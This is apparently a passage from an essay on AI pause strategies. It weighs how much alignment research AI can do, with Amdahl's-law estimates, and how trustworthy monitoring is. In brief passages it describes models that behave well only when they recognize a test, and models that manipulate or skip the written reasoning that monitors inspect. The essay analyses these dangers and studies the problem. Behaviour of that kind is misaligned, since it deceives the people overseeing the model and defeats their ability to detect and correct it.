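The gaps that would make a plateau at human level more stable also make AI less useful for the work the plateau is meant to allow. Under Plan A, AIs would do much of that work, and OpenAI likewise hopes that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. But alignment research depends more on judgment than programming does. The proposals in TASTE were about AI safety, so the models' shortfall there is a gap in this field.

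Some alignment problems can be scored, like the supervision problem on which Claude agents outperformed two human researchers. It is much harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it is not being observed. A mistake here resembles a silent error, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test gets the same test results as a safe one.

The best available check is also getting weaker. Researchers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Pachocki warns that advanced models can manipulate this text, and that they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much people can trust their monitoring.

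By Amdahl's law, the share of alignment research that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up the whole. If AI can do only half of the research, and does that half 20 times as fast, a ten-year pause would bring about 19 years' worth of work at the old pace, and no number of extra copies could bring it above 20. If AI could do 90 percent, the same pause would bring about 69 years' worth. While training continues, there is also a danger that capabilities could outpace alignment. If AI sped up 80 percent of capability research and 50 percent of alignment research by the same factor of 20, capabilities would advance 4.2 times as fast as before and alignment only 1.9 times. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

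Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But Kahn also quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems".

A pause at today's level would keep AI dependent on human judgment, but people would have to do most of the hardest alignment research themselves. Plan A would delay the pause until AI matches top experts. By then AI would be much better at alignment research, but the gaps in judgment would already have closed, so only the agreement could keep AI at that level.
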